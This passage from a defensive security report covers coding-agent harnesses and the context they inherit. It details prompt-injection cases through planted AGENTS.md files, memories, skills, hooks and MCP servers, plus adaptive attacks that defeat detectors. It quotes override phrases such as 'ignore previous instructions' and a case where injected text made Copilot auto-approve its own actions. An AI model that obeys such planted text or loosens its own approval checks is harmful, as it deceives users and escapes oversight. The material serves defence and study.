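Claude Code's transcript has had large gaps. Zechner (2025), who developed the Pi harness, found that the transcript lacked the system prompt, the tool definitions and the requests that Claude Code sent to Haiku, a smaller model. To get them, Zechner added JavaScript to Claude Code that copied every request and response to a separate file.

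It's less clear whether the transcript includes text from hooks. Anthropic says Claude Code saves this text without showing it as a chat message, but Saha found some of it missing from the log. The two accounts may describe different versions of Claude Code. An operator can check by writing a hook that adds a known phrase and searching the transcript for it.

Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default. Users can shorten the period to one day or stop Claude Code from writing transcripts at all, which protects their secrets but removes evidence. Apache SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring project, examined one user's prompt history while building a tool to read transcripts. Its *Claude Code Adapter* reports that 330 of the 345 sessions in that history (96 percent) had no surviving transcript. In 12 of 41 session folders, the main transcript was gone but the helper agents'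 records remained.

When Claude Code cleans up old session transcripts, it doesn't delete the agent's saved memories. A note can therefore keep loading into new sessions long after the transcript of the session that produced it is gone. If the note came from a web page, the evidence of that may be gone too.

### Load events and full requests

Claude Code can also send records to a monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for reporting what a program does. Operators have to turn this on. They can record three kinds of information that bear on inherited text:

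| Record | What it shows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-load event | Each CLAUDE.md or rules file that loads, and why | No event for an AGENTS.md that Claude Code reads directly |
| Tool events | Which tools ran and how each call got approval | No command text unless the operator asks for it |
| Request export | The system prompt, messages and tool definitions | The model's earlier reasoning, and possibly the end of a long request |

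The instruction-load event is a hook, separate from the OpenTelemetry records, so the operator must supply a command that logs it. The event shows whether a file loaded at launch or because the agent entered a subfolder, but it can't stop a file from loading. Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md in projects without a CLAUDE.md, and the log may have no entry for that file even when it is the project's only instruction file. If a CLAUDE.md imports the AGENTS.md, Claude Code does record the load.

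The request export is the most complete record. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code can either put each request in the log, where it cuts the text at 60 KB by default, or save it in full to a file. At roughly four characters per token, the login-bug session above would reach about 79,000 characters by the end of its first task, well over the limit of 61,440. The file is therefore the better choice for an operator investigating inherited text.

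According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code ignores project settings that would turn on the export of these records, redirect it or capture more text. But a project's settings can turn off a type of record, unless the organisation's managed settings or the environment in which Claude Code starts already set that option. Someone who downloads a hostile project could therefore lose the log of what happened there.

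Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can export prompts, requests, tool use and errors on Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page. An operator of an open-source harness such as Codex or Gemini CLI can add code that prints each request before it leaves the machine, as Li and colleagues did.

Full requests include the whole conversation and any secrets the agent has read, so a company that keeps them for investigations has to protect them.

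### Tracing an unexpected package install

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing date test. The agent installs a package the developer has never heard of, edits one line and reports that the test passes.

An agent may install a package because the model chose it, a line in CLAUDE.md required it, an old memory recommended it, or the agent found it in a README. The command and the reply could be identical in all these cases, so a reviewer who sees only those can't tell whether the cause was the user, the model or an inherited file.

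The approval record doesn't show who thought of the command either. It shows whether a user clicked "yes" or the approval was automatic, but a user who approved the command may not have thought of it. If the approval was automatic, the record doesn't show which setting allowed it.

Now suppose the operator had turned on the details of tool calls and saved every request to a file. The reviewer can work backward from the command:

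1. Find the tool event for the install, which includes the ID of the model's response that asked for it.
2. Use that ID to find the exported response, which includes the ID of the request that produced it.
3. Open that request and search for the package's name.

Anthropic added the first step's ID in version 2.1.310 and the second step's ID in version 2.1.274. In older versions, the reviewer would have to match the records by time and content.

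| What the reviewer finds | Likely source of the install |
|---|---|
| No tool event for the command | A hook, an MCP server or another program |
| The package's name in what the user typed | The user |
| The name in an instruction or memory file | Inherited text |
| The name only in a tool's output | Something the agent read during the task |
| The name nowhere in the request | The model, or an instruction that didn't name the package |

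Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md under the same user role as the developer's prompt, so a reviewer can't tell the two apart by message role alone. Anthropic provides a separate event for each submitted prompt, which the reviewer can compare with the request if the operator chose to log the prompt's text. A simple text search can also miss a name written in invisible characters.

Finding the package's name in CLAUDE.md still doesn't prove that the file caused the install. The model might have picked the same package anyway, and models sometimes recognise a planted rule and refuse to follow it but leave it in the file. A stronger test is to repeat the task with and without the line that names the package. If the agent installed the package in all five runs with the line and in none of the five without it, chance would be a poor explanation. If the line had no effect and five of the ten runs ended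 in an install, all five would be runs with the line only once in 252 times.

When the reviewer doesn't know which source to suspect, Anthropic suggests starting Claude Code with the `--safe-mode` option, which turns off CLAUDE.md, saved memories, skills, plugins, MCP servers and most hooks. If the behaviour no longer appears in repeated runs, the reviewer can test those sources one by one. Hooks from the organisation's managed settings stay on, so the result doesn't rule them out.

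The last step is to find out who wrote the line. For a project file, Git's history normally shows which account added it. For a memory, the best evidence is the transcript of the session that saved it, if the transcript still exists.

### Reviewers that load instructions from the change

Some projects have an agent review each proposed change before a person does. The agent usually works in a copy of the project that includes the change, and its harness loads context from that copy. The person who proposed the change may therefore have written part of the agent's instructions. Li and colleagues demonstrated this problem in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code.

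The harness loads this text before anyone has accepted the change. The text can include instructions on what the reviewing agent should conclude, or it can displace the maintainers' instructions so that the agent no longer applies their security rules. In either case, the maintainers may see only an approval, which looks the same as one the agent reached on the merits.

Reading the changed lines helps, but it can miss text that entered the agent's context, such as a commit message. A second agent in the same working copy would inherit the same text, so its agreement would be weak evidence that the first agent was right.

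A useful record would list the instructions loaded for the review and mark any that differ from the project's accepted version. People also propose honest edits to AGENTS.md, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. Even then, the agent is reviewing a file that is already part of its instructions, and maintainers should know that when they read its review.

### The planted-marker test

All these records depend on knowing where text can come from. To confirm the candidates on their language model's list, Li and colleagues planted a random marker in each one and tested it as follows:

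1. Add code to the harness that records each request to the model, and build that version inside a container.
2. Put a random string in the candidate source, such as a settings file or a skill description.
3. Start the harness in a project folder and send a harmless message such as "hello".
4. Search the recorded request for the string. If it is there, note the role of the message that contains it.
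5. Start the harness a second time in the same project and once in a different folder, then compare the three results.

| First launch in the project | Second launch in the project | Launch elsewhere | Scope of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| String appears | String appears | String appears | All of the user's projects |
| String appears | String appears | No string | One project |
| String appears | No string, or a different one | No string | One session |

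A language model wrote the instructions for setting up each test, but an ordinary program generated the strings and looked for matches. The model never received the strings, so it couldn't produce a false match by repeating one.

The accuracy figures for this work measure two different steps. The first is how well the language model read the code to list candidate sources. Li and colleagues compared this list with their own manual inventories. It included 28 of 30 sources in Codex (93 percent) and 38 of 42 in Gemini CLI (which they report as 91 percent), with one false source in Gemini CLI and none in Codex. The second step is the marker test, which confirmed 93.4 percent of the eligible sources.

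Both steps can miss sources. If the rates for Codex and Gemini CLI held for the other harnesses, the list would include about 92 percent of sources and the markers would confirm about 93 percent of those, leaving roughly one in seven of all sources unconfirmed. This is a rough estimate. The same researchers also made the manual inventories, so a source that both they and the language model overlooked wouldn't count as a miss.

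A marker that appears in a request is strong evidence that the source reaches the model. Its absence is much weaker evidence that the source doesn't, because the source may load only under a condition that the test didn't recreate. The recording would also miss any text that the provider adds on its own servers, because the harness never sends it.

A marker does not show whether a source can hold a useful instruction, because some sources only have room for a short random string.

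Operators can run a smaller version of the test without changing any code. They can add a random word to a file they suspect is entering the context, turn on Claude Code's request export, and search the exported requests for that word. The result applies to their own version and settings, which may differ from those the researchers tested.

### A manifest of context sources

Li and colleagues propose that vendors publish a context manifest listing every source a harness can load, along with each source's role, scope and loading rules. They compare it to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that users can check whether any has a known flaw.

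A manifest would provide information that a captured request can't. Breunig (2026) makes this point in *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt*, after studying Claude Code's leaked source code: "We can extract a final prompt, but we can't see how it was built." Some parts of the prompt are always present, while others depend on conditions such as which tools are available. Someone who captures ten requests may therefore miss a source that loads only under a condition none of them met.

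Li and colleagues confirmed an average of 23.5 sources per harness. A security team could read a list of that length in a few minutes and decide which files to watch.

However, a manifest would be less specific than a bill of materials, which can identify the exact components in a release. The manifest would identify places whose contents change from one user to the next. It could show that Claude Code loads recent commit messages into the system prompt, but not what those messages contained on Tuesday, who wrote them or whether the model acted on them. To investigate the package install, the reviewer would still need the request.

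A manifest would also go out of date quickly. By July, Barbaste and colleagues had to substantially revise three of their April 2026 observations about harnesses. A vendor would need to publish a manifest with every release, preferably generated from the code. Outsiders could then check it with planted markers.

Publishing the list could help attackers of closed products choose where to put their text. For an open harness, attackers can already have a language model read the source code, as Li and colleagues did. Operators have less reason to do that work for every update, so they would probably gain more from a published list than attackers would.

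Li and colleagues don't name any vendor that has adopted the proposal. Anthropic publishes parts of what a manifest would contain, including which files load at launch and which events load others later. But the information is spread over several pages, and the company's guided tour marks what the user can see without giving the role and scope of every source.

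## Limiting what is loaded and what it can do

An operator who knows what a harness loads can decide what to leave out, what to check, and what the agent may do once the rest has loaded. None of these choices stops every attack on its own, and most make the agent less convenient to use.

### Leaving sources out

An isolated run removes the most text. With the `--bare` option, Claude Code starts without hooks, skills, custom commands, helper agents, plugins, MCP servers, auto memory or CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, the agent can still use the shell and read and edit files, and skills still load from any folder the user passes with `--add-dir`. Anthropic recommends the option for automated jobs that need the same result on every machine.

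In bare mode, Claude Code wouldn't have loaded the CLAUDE.md that Forever Security used to redirect a user's requests, the memories that Cisco's install script overwrote, or the Miasma worm's hook. But the agent can still open any of these files as part of its task. In its description of bare mode, Anthropic doesn't say whether recent commit messages or the environment variables in a project's settings are skipped, so an operator who needs to exclude them would have to test whether they still load.

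The agent also loses the instructions the team wrote for it. In experiments, instruction files made little difference to how many tasks agents solved, so the loss probably shows up more as missed house conventions and wasted time. Without its AGENTS.md, for example, the agent in Khatri's compiler project kept starting a 20-minute test suite. An operator can avoid this by supplying the needed text by name.

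Companies can instead list what they permit. An example in Anthropic's *managed settings* blocks two file reads, turns off Claude Code's permissive mode, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users, projects and the command line. Companies can also list the MCP servers they permit. According to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, users can add any server if the company sets no list, and none if the list is empty. A separate list of forbidden servers takes precedence over the list of permitted ones.

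An empty list of permitted servers should have stopped the "playwright" server that Immersive Labs hid in a proposed change. A list that matched servers only by name would be weaker, because an attacker can reuse a permitted name. Cursor's approvals had that flaw in 2025. With a strict list, a developer who needs a new tool has to wait for an administrator.

Lists of what may load can have exceptions too. Hermes Agent requires users to enable plugins and list MCP servers in its settings, but its messaging service runs any valid hook placed in a certain folder without asking, even in safe mode. Nous Research's *Security* defends this by arguing that anyone who can write to that folder could already run code by editing the settings. The argument is sound for a person or program with full access to the account, but less convincing for an agent that has just read a malicious file, because Hermes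 Agent doesn't protect the hooks folder from the agent's own file tools.

### Trusting a folder or a branch

Folder trust works if the harness asks before it runs anything from the project and the user refuses when in doubt. Whether the user refuses depends partly on what the dialog discloses. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. If they wouldn't run the script, they should open the project in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

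Datadog Security Labs also provide a search command that finds settings that can start programs. They warn that an empty result doesn't prove a project is safe, because an attacker needs only one hiding place that the reviewer misses. A disposable environment doesn't depend on this search, but the developer has to set it up and work without their usual accounts.

Approving a skill has the same weakness as trusting a folder, because one decision covers everything the skill does later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* traces part of the problem to the skills standard, which doesn't require skills to declare what they need in a form that harnesses must enforce. Users therefore can't tell whether a sandbox is tight enough for a particular skill. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, had to list their operations in advance and could perform no others, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin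 before publication. But writing that list required knowing how to program, and few developers or users adopted plugins. Skills spread quickly partly because anyone who can write instructions can make one.

For code review, maintainers can have the harness load instructions and settings only from the branch they have already accepted. The harness starts in a copy of that branch, and the agent receives the proposed change as text to examine. If the change includes a new AGENTS.md, the agent reviews the file, but the harness does not load it as instructions.

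This rule would have blocked the attacks on reviewing agents that Li and colleagues demonstrated through files in a proposed change. It would also have kept Claude Code from starting the "playwright" server. An attacker could still put an instruction in a code comment, which the model would read as material under review. If the agent has to run the proposed code, it also needs a sandbox. The rule is a small inconvenience because a legitimate improvement to AGENTS.md takes effect only after someone accepts it. The rule is based on how harnesses load files, not on measured success rates.

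### Scanning text as it loads

Hermes Agent scans each context file before adding it to the prompt. Nous Research lists the patterns it looks for, including "ignore previous instructions", "do not tell the user", hidden HTML comments, commands that print a password file, and invisible characters. If a project file matches any of them, Hermes Agent blocks the whole file and puts a one-line notice in its place.

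The scan should catch the zero-width text in the TrapDoor campaign's files, but blocking a whole file can also cause harm. For example, a team's AGENTS.md might forbid running `cat .env`, which prints a file of secrets. Because that rule contains one of the listed patterns, the scanner could discard the whole file, including every other security rule in it. A contributor could also disable a team's instructions by adding a flagged phrase to the file.

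Nous Research have recognised this problem for SOUL.md, the user's own file about the agent's character. Security guidance in that file may quote an attack phrase, so Hermes Agent shows a warning but still loads the file. The exemption doesn't apply to a SOUL.md that came with someone else's profile, or to project files, which are just as likely to contain security guidance.

The scanner also misses attacks. NVIDIA's planted AGENTS.md includes an instruction not to "mention" the added delay and a claim that its directives "supersede" the user's. Neither wording matches the phrases Nous Research list, though the scanner's actual patterns may be broader. VulDB's *Submit #812227* reports that a version from April 2026 missed a familiar attack phrase that had been slightly reworded. Nous Research describe the patterns as "heuristics, not semantic intent detection" and tell users to review shared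 files themselves.

A language model can serve as a more flexible scanner because it can recognise a paraphrased malicious request. But *SkillShield* (2026), a paper on protecting coding agents, lists attacks that instead hide the request in ciphers, pictures made of text characters, and harmless-looking stories.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

Many defences look strong because their developers tested them on a fixed set of attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), which concerns users who try to make a model break its own rules, explains that such tests are weak because an attacker can read each response, revise the next attempt, and learn which attacks get past the defence.

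*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers of this kind. In the paper's automated search, a language model rewrites a pool of attack texts. A program tries each one on the defended system and scores the result, and the best texts go into the next round. For defences that used a detector, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score. Most tests on agents used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which attack text appears in tool output.

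| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model knows which parts to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector checks the text | Above 90% |
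| PIGuard | A separate detector checks the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had kept the attack success rate as low as 1 percent against the benchmark's fixed attacks, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2 percent. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes, and the entrants beat every challenge. The automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time on a subset of challenges that the entrants also attempted, while the entrants collectively succeeded 100 percent of the time.

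These figures show that a determined attacker can get through, but they don't measure how often an ordinary attack will. The researchers allowed large amounts of computing and many attempts, and the models they used, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest. Someone who leaves an AGENTS.md in a stranger's project gets no score, but they can first practise on their own copy of an open-source harness, much as Zhang and colleagues trained their emails on an imitation agent before sending any to the target.

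Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, reviewed 78 studies and reached a similarly bleak conclusion. They report that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85 percent of the time against leading defences, and that most of the 18 defences they examined stop fewer than half of sophisticated attacks. (Their main text counts 12 defences.)

The review adds less evidence than the number of studies suggests. It ran no experiments, and it takes its results on adaptive attacks from Nasr and colleagues, with some errors. It reports 89 percent for PIGuard instead of 71, and 78 percent for Model Armor instead of more than 90. It also credits them with results for two defences they didn't test. Elsewhere in the review, "85%+" is the share of attack types that worked on at least one product, not a success rate.

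The review includes one set of results directly about rules files. The AIShellJack project tried 314 malicious texts in these files and similar material. The texts succeeded in 41 percent of cases when they aimed to keep a foothold on the machine and in 84 percent when they aimed to steal data. These figures don't measure how well any remedy works.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to add and stop careless attacks, but they found that stacking several didn't solve the problem.

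### Why a filter can't go by form alone

One text that got past the Protect AI detector read like an office memo about a new company policy, which required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain tracking file. Nasr and colleagues observe that a detector can't flag such text, especially out of context, without also flagging harmless text much more often.

The difficulty is greater for instruction files, because legitimate ones also tell agents to run scripts, install packages and contact particular servers.

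The limit can be put exactly. Let *x* be the text of an instruction and *o* its circumstances, such as who wrote it and what the script it names will do. Let h(x, o) be 1 if following the instruction does harm and 0 if it doesn't. A filter that reads only the text computes some f(x). Now suppose the same text is harmless in one project and harmful in another:

h(x, o₁) = 0 and h(x, o₂) = 1

A filter that sees only the text of an instruction gives the same answer in every project, so it will be wrong somewhere if the text should be allowed in one project and blocked in another. "Run setup.sh before each task" is one example. Another is an instruction to send requests through the company's gateway, which Forever Security used in its test and which a real company might give its staff. A filter with a list of the company's servers could tell the company's gateway from someone else's, but it would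 then be relying on knowledge of the company as well as the text.

Invisible characters are easier to filter because honest authors rarely need a hidden sentence, so finding one is a good reason to stop. The filter still has to allow the invisible characters that emoji and some scripts normally use.

Maloyan and Namiot compare the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. Maloyan and Namiot know of no equivalent for language models. Even a perfect separation of commands from data would leave instruction files unprotected, because they belong with the commands. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* makes the same point about skills, whose main file consists entirely of instructions.

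### Giving inherited text a lower role

A harness can also give a loaded file less authority. Codex and Claude Code already put project instruction files in the user role, which ranks below the system role that most other harnesses use. After Cisco's report, Anthropic also removed user memories from the system prompt.

Giving an instruction file a lower role doesn't stop an extra instruction that conflicts with nothing, such as "install this package first". It also weakens legitimate rules. If a company's AGENTS.md forbids committing passwords but has only the user role, a developer can override that rule with a careless request.

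The evidence that a lower role prevents attacks is thin. Li and colleagues found that text copied between sources changed the agent's behaviour on 63 percent of paths in Codex and 75 percent in Claude Code. In the six harnesses they name as giving project files the system role, the figure ranged from 46 to 78 percent. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the role, because the harnesses also have different sources. A direct test would load the same file in the same harness under each role.

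Nasr and colleagues attacked models trained to resist injection, and their attacks mostly worked by imitating a system message within the outside text. Labeling that text accurately therefore didn't guarantee that the model would treat it as labeled.

### Approval for risky actions

Once the text has loaded, a harness can still check what the agent tries to do. Maloyan and Namiot propose four levels for coding agents:

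| Level | Actions |
|---|---|
| Silent | Reading files within the project |
| Logged | Writing to project files |
| Confirmed | Shell commands, network requests, access to other projects |
| Blocked | Access to credentials, changes to the system |

Under this scheme, the harness would have blocked the credential copying in Waizman's test of Codex and asked the user before following the instruction in the Downloads folder's AGENTS.md to install a package. But coding agents run shell commands constantly, so the harness would ask many questions, and a person who has approved forty commands in a row may not read the next one.

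Vendors therefore use a model to answer some of the permission questions. In Hermes Agent's default mode, a second model approves low-risk commands, refuses clearly dangerous ones and passes the rest to the user. Claude Code has a similar feature called auto mode. In version 2.1.283, Anthropic made it the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Auto mode's reviewing model doesn't receive tool results, so hostile text on a web page can't influence it directly. But CLAUDE.md isn't a tool result, so this precaution alone doesn't keep inherited instructions away from the reviewer.

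A harness needs a default for when nobody is present to answer. Hermes Agent refuses dangerous commands in scheduled and one-off runs unless the user has changed the setting, and it treats an unanswered question as a refusal after five minutes. This applies only to commands it recognises as dangerous. Its published list includes recursive deletion and changes to system folders, but not copying a credentials file to a temporary folder, as in Waizman's test. Uploading such a file with curl, a common file transfer tool, does trigger the check.

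Requiring approval for the agent's actions also wouldn't have stopped the hooks, MCP servers and skill commands in earlier attacks, because the harness started them itself.

### Sandboxes, network limits and narrow credentials

A sandbox limits what a command can do, no matter where the command came from. Barbaste and colleagues found that protection in the harnesses they studied ranged from Mini-SWE-Agent, which limits only cost and the number of steps, to Codex, which has policy rules, a model that reviews requests, and a sandbox for each of three operating systems.

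Hermes Agent can run commands in a container with most system privileges removed and none of the host's environment variables, which often hold keys. Commands inside the container can't harm the host, so Hermes doesn't ask the user about dangerous ones, which makes the safer setting more convenient too. But users often need to give the agent a credential, and Nous Research warns that any code in the container can read it and send it elsewhere.

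A sandbox's protection depends on what it restricts and which tools it covers. Codex's sandbox let the agent follow Waizman's planted instruction and read cloud keys, but stopped it from sending them out. Gemini CLI's sandbox didn't cover the program's own memory tool, which wrote outside the sandbox. Hermes Agent's web tools block requests to addresses on the user's private network, but the same requests from its terminal don't go through that check.

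Narrow credentials limit the damage when the other limits fail. The Miasma worm spread by using stolen GitHub tokens to write to other projects, and a token that worked for only one project would have confined the worm to that project. Narrow credentials take more administrative work, since someone has to create, track and renew many small permissions instead of one large one.

Maloyan and Namiot recommend Meta's "Rule of Two", which says an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and change things or communicate with the outside. A coding agent working in a stranger's project on a developer's laptop usually does all three. Moving it to a machine without credentials removes its access to sensitive data.

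NVIDIA's attack could happen in a set-up that satisfies the rule, because the agent had no internet access and the attack used no secrets. The harm came through an edit to the program's code, and editing that code was the job the user had given the agent.

Limits on actions have better reported results than filters. Maloyan and Namiot cite Progent, which lets developers write rules for what each tool may do. It reduced the attack success rate from 41.2 percent to 2.2 percent. They also cite Google DeepMind's CaMeL, in which one model plans the work from the user's request and another reads outside text but cannot use tools. CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, so the guarantee meant giving up some tasks. Neither system was among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

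CaMeL's guarantee also depends on which text the harness treats as outside text. A harness that included AGENTS.md in the user's request would pass a planted AGENTS.md to the model that makes the plan.

### When the attack only changes the advice

In reply to the argument about filters, these results support the view that a defence doesn't have to separate good instructions from bad ones if it limits what any instruction can achieve. A network block stops an agent from sending out a stolen key, whether AGENTS.md, a web page or the model's own mistake led to the attempt. The operator only has to decide which actions the task needs, which is usually easier than judging instructions written by a stranger.

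The reply is largely right about theft and destruction, but it fails when the harm lies in what the agent tells the user. When the memory Cisco planted led Claude Code to recommend putting an API key directly in a project's code, the agent was only answering a question. It opened no connection and touched no protected file, so no sandbox or approval step would have interrupted it. The planted credit card recommendation in Gadgil and colleagues' experiment worked the same way.

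An action limit may still help after a user takes the bad advice in Cisco's example, because a program that searches new code for keys could stop the code from being published. There is no such check for a credit card. A user could ask the same question again in an isolated run and compare the answers, but only if they had a reason to be suspicious, and the planted advice was meant to avoid raising suspicion. For attacks on advice, operators have to rely mainly on limiting what enters the context and who can write to the files it comes from.

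### Protecting the files between sessions

Many attacks depend on changing a file that the harness will load later. The simplest protection is to make settings, instruction and memory files read-only for the agent and the programs it runs. NVIDIA recommends restricting which configuration files agents can read and write, and enforcing those limits with endpoint security software (programs that control what may run or change on a computer) or central management.

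A flaw in GitHub Copilot shows why settings most need to be read-only. In an attack that Maloyan and Namiot describe, text in a bug report led Copilot to add a line to the editor's settings that automatically approved all of Copilot's later actions. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring that the user, rather than Copilot, turn that setting on. Read-only settings would also have stopped Codex from adding the attacker's MCP server in Forever Security's test.

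The protection has to cover every route to the file. Hermes Agent blocks its file tools from writing to keys and password stores, but its terminal runs as the same user and can overwrite them. Nous Research says the restriction "does not sandbox a hostile or compromised agent". Hermes Agent's main settings file, which holds the approval mode, also stays writable by default. Read-only status must also stop code from creating new files, since NVIDIA's library wrote its own AGENTS.md and a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox let code create a settings file where none existed.

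A read-only memory can't collect new lessons, so users lose the feature they turned it on for. As a compromise, the agent can propose notes for the user to approve, but this brings back the problem of asking the user too many questions.

A team can require a named person to approve any change to a shared project's instruction or settings files. That would give maintainers a chance to catch the changes that TrapDoor's author proposed to open-source projects, provided their review page shows hidden characters. It might also have slowed Miasma, if the stolen tokens couldn't be used to bypass the rule. It wouldn't have caught NVIDIA's planted file, which Git didn't track, or a planted file in a Downloads folder.

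NVIDIA also suggests using security agents to inspect changes that other agents write, because people can't keep up with the volume. In its own demonstration, however, a comment in the code caused a second model to leave the delay out of its summary, which is a reason not to rely on this alone. NVIDIA's advice to fix the exact version of each dependency would block a malicious update but not a package that was already malicious when the team chose it.

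Memories could also carry an expiry date or a label showing where they came from. An expiry date limits how long a false memory lasts, but it also causes true ones to be forgotten. It offers little protection before that date. Huang and colleagues' calendar rule, for example, persisted through several harmless sessions.

Maloyan and Namiot recommend recording which inputs each output depends on, so that an investigator can trace a bad note or the harness can give it less weight. The harness would have to write this record, because an email that can control the content of a note could also control the source listed for it. The record would also have to stay with the text whenever the agent copied it elsewhere. Hermes Agent already puts the path of each AGENTS.md above its text, but the path doesn't show who wrote the text. Maloyan and Namiot's questions for future research include how to remove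 poisoned text from long sessions and how much usefulness would be lost by doing so.

### Matching defences to cases

The matches below follow from how each attack worked. In most cases nobody has rerun the attack with the defence in place.

| Case | Defence that would probably have stopped it | Defence that would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible text in a Cursor rules file (Karliner) | Scanning for invisible characters | Human review of the visible text |
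| AGENTS.md that copied cloud credentials (Waizman) | A sandbox that blocks reading credential files | A network block, which stops only the upload |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads (Forever Security) | Read-only settings; approval for installing packages | Folder trust, once the user has worked there |
| AGENTS.md written by a dependency (NVIDIA) | A block on new instruction files; human review of the changed lines | Network limits; a model's summary of the change |
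| API key sent before the trust question (Donenfeld and Vanunu) | A network limit that permits only known servers | Folder trust, which came too late |
| Skill that uploaded a GitHub token as it loaded (Datadog Security Labs) | Turning off commands in unmanaged skills; an environment without the token | The model's refusal |
| MCP server in a proposed change (Immersive Labs) | Settings from the approved branch; an empty list of permitted servers | Folder trust granted months earlier |
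| Hooks that the Miasma worm added | An isolated run; required review, if the stolen token can't bypass it | Folder trust in a colleague's project |
| Hidden GEMINI.md that saved a memory for all projects (Li and colleagues) | Write protection for the user's memory file | A sandbox that doesn't cover the memory tool |
| False memory from an email (Zhang and colleagues) | User approval for each new memory | Expiry, if the next session comes first |
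| Bad security advice from memory (Cisco) | An isolated run; memory files that install scripts can't change | Approvals and network limits on the agent |
| Credit card recommendation (Gadgil and colleagues) | Human review of the behaviour rules | Every limit on actions |
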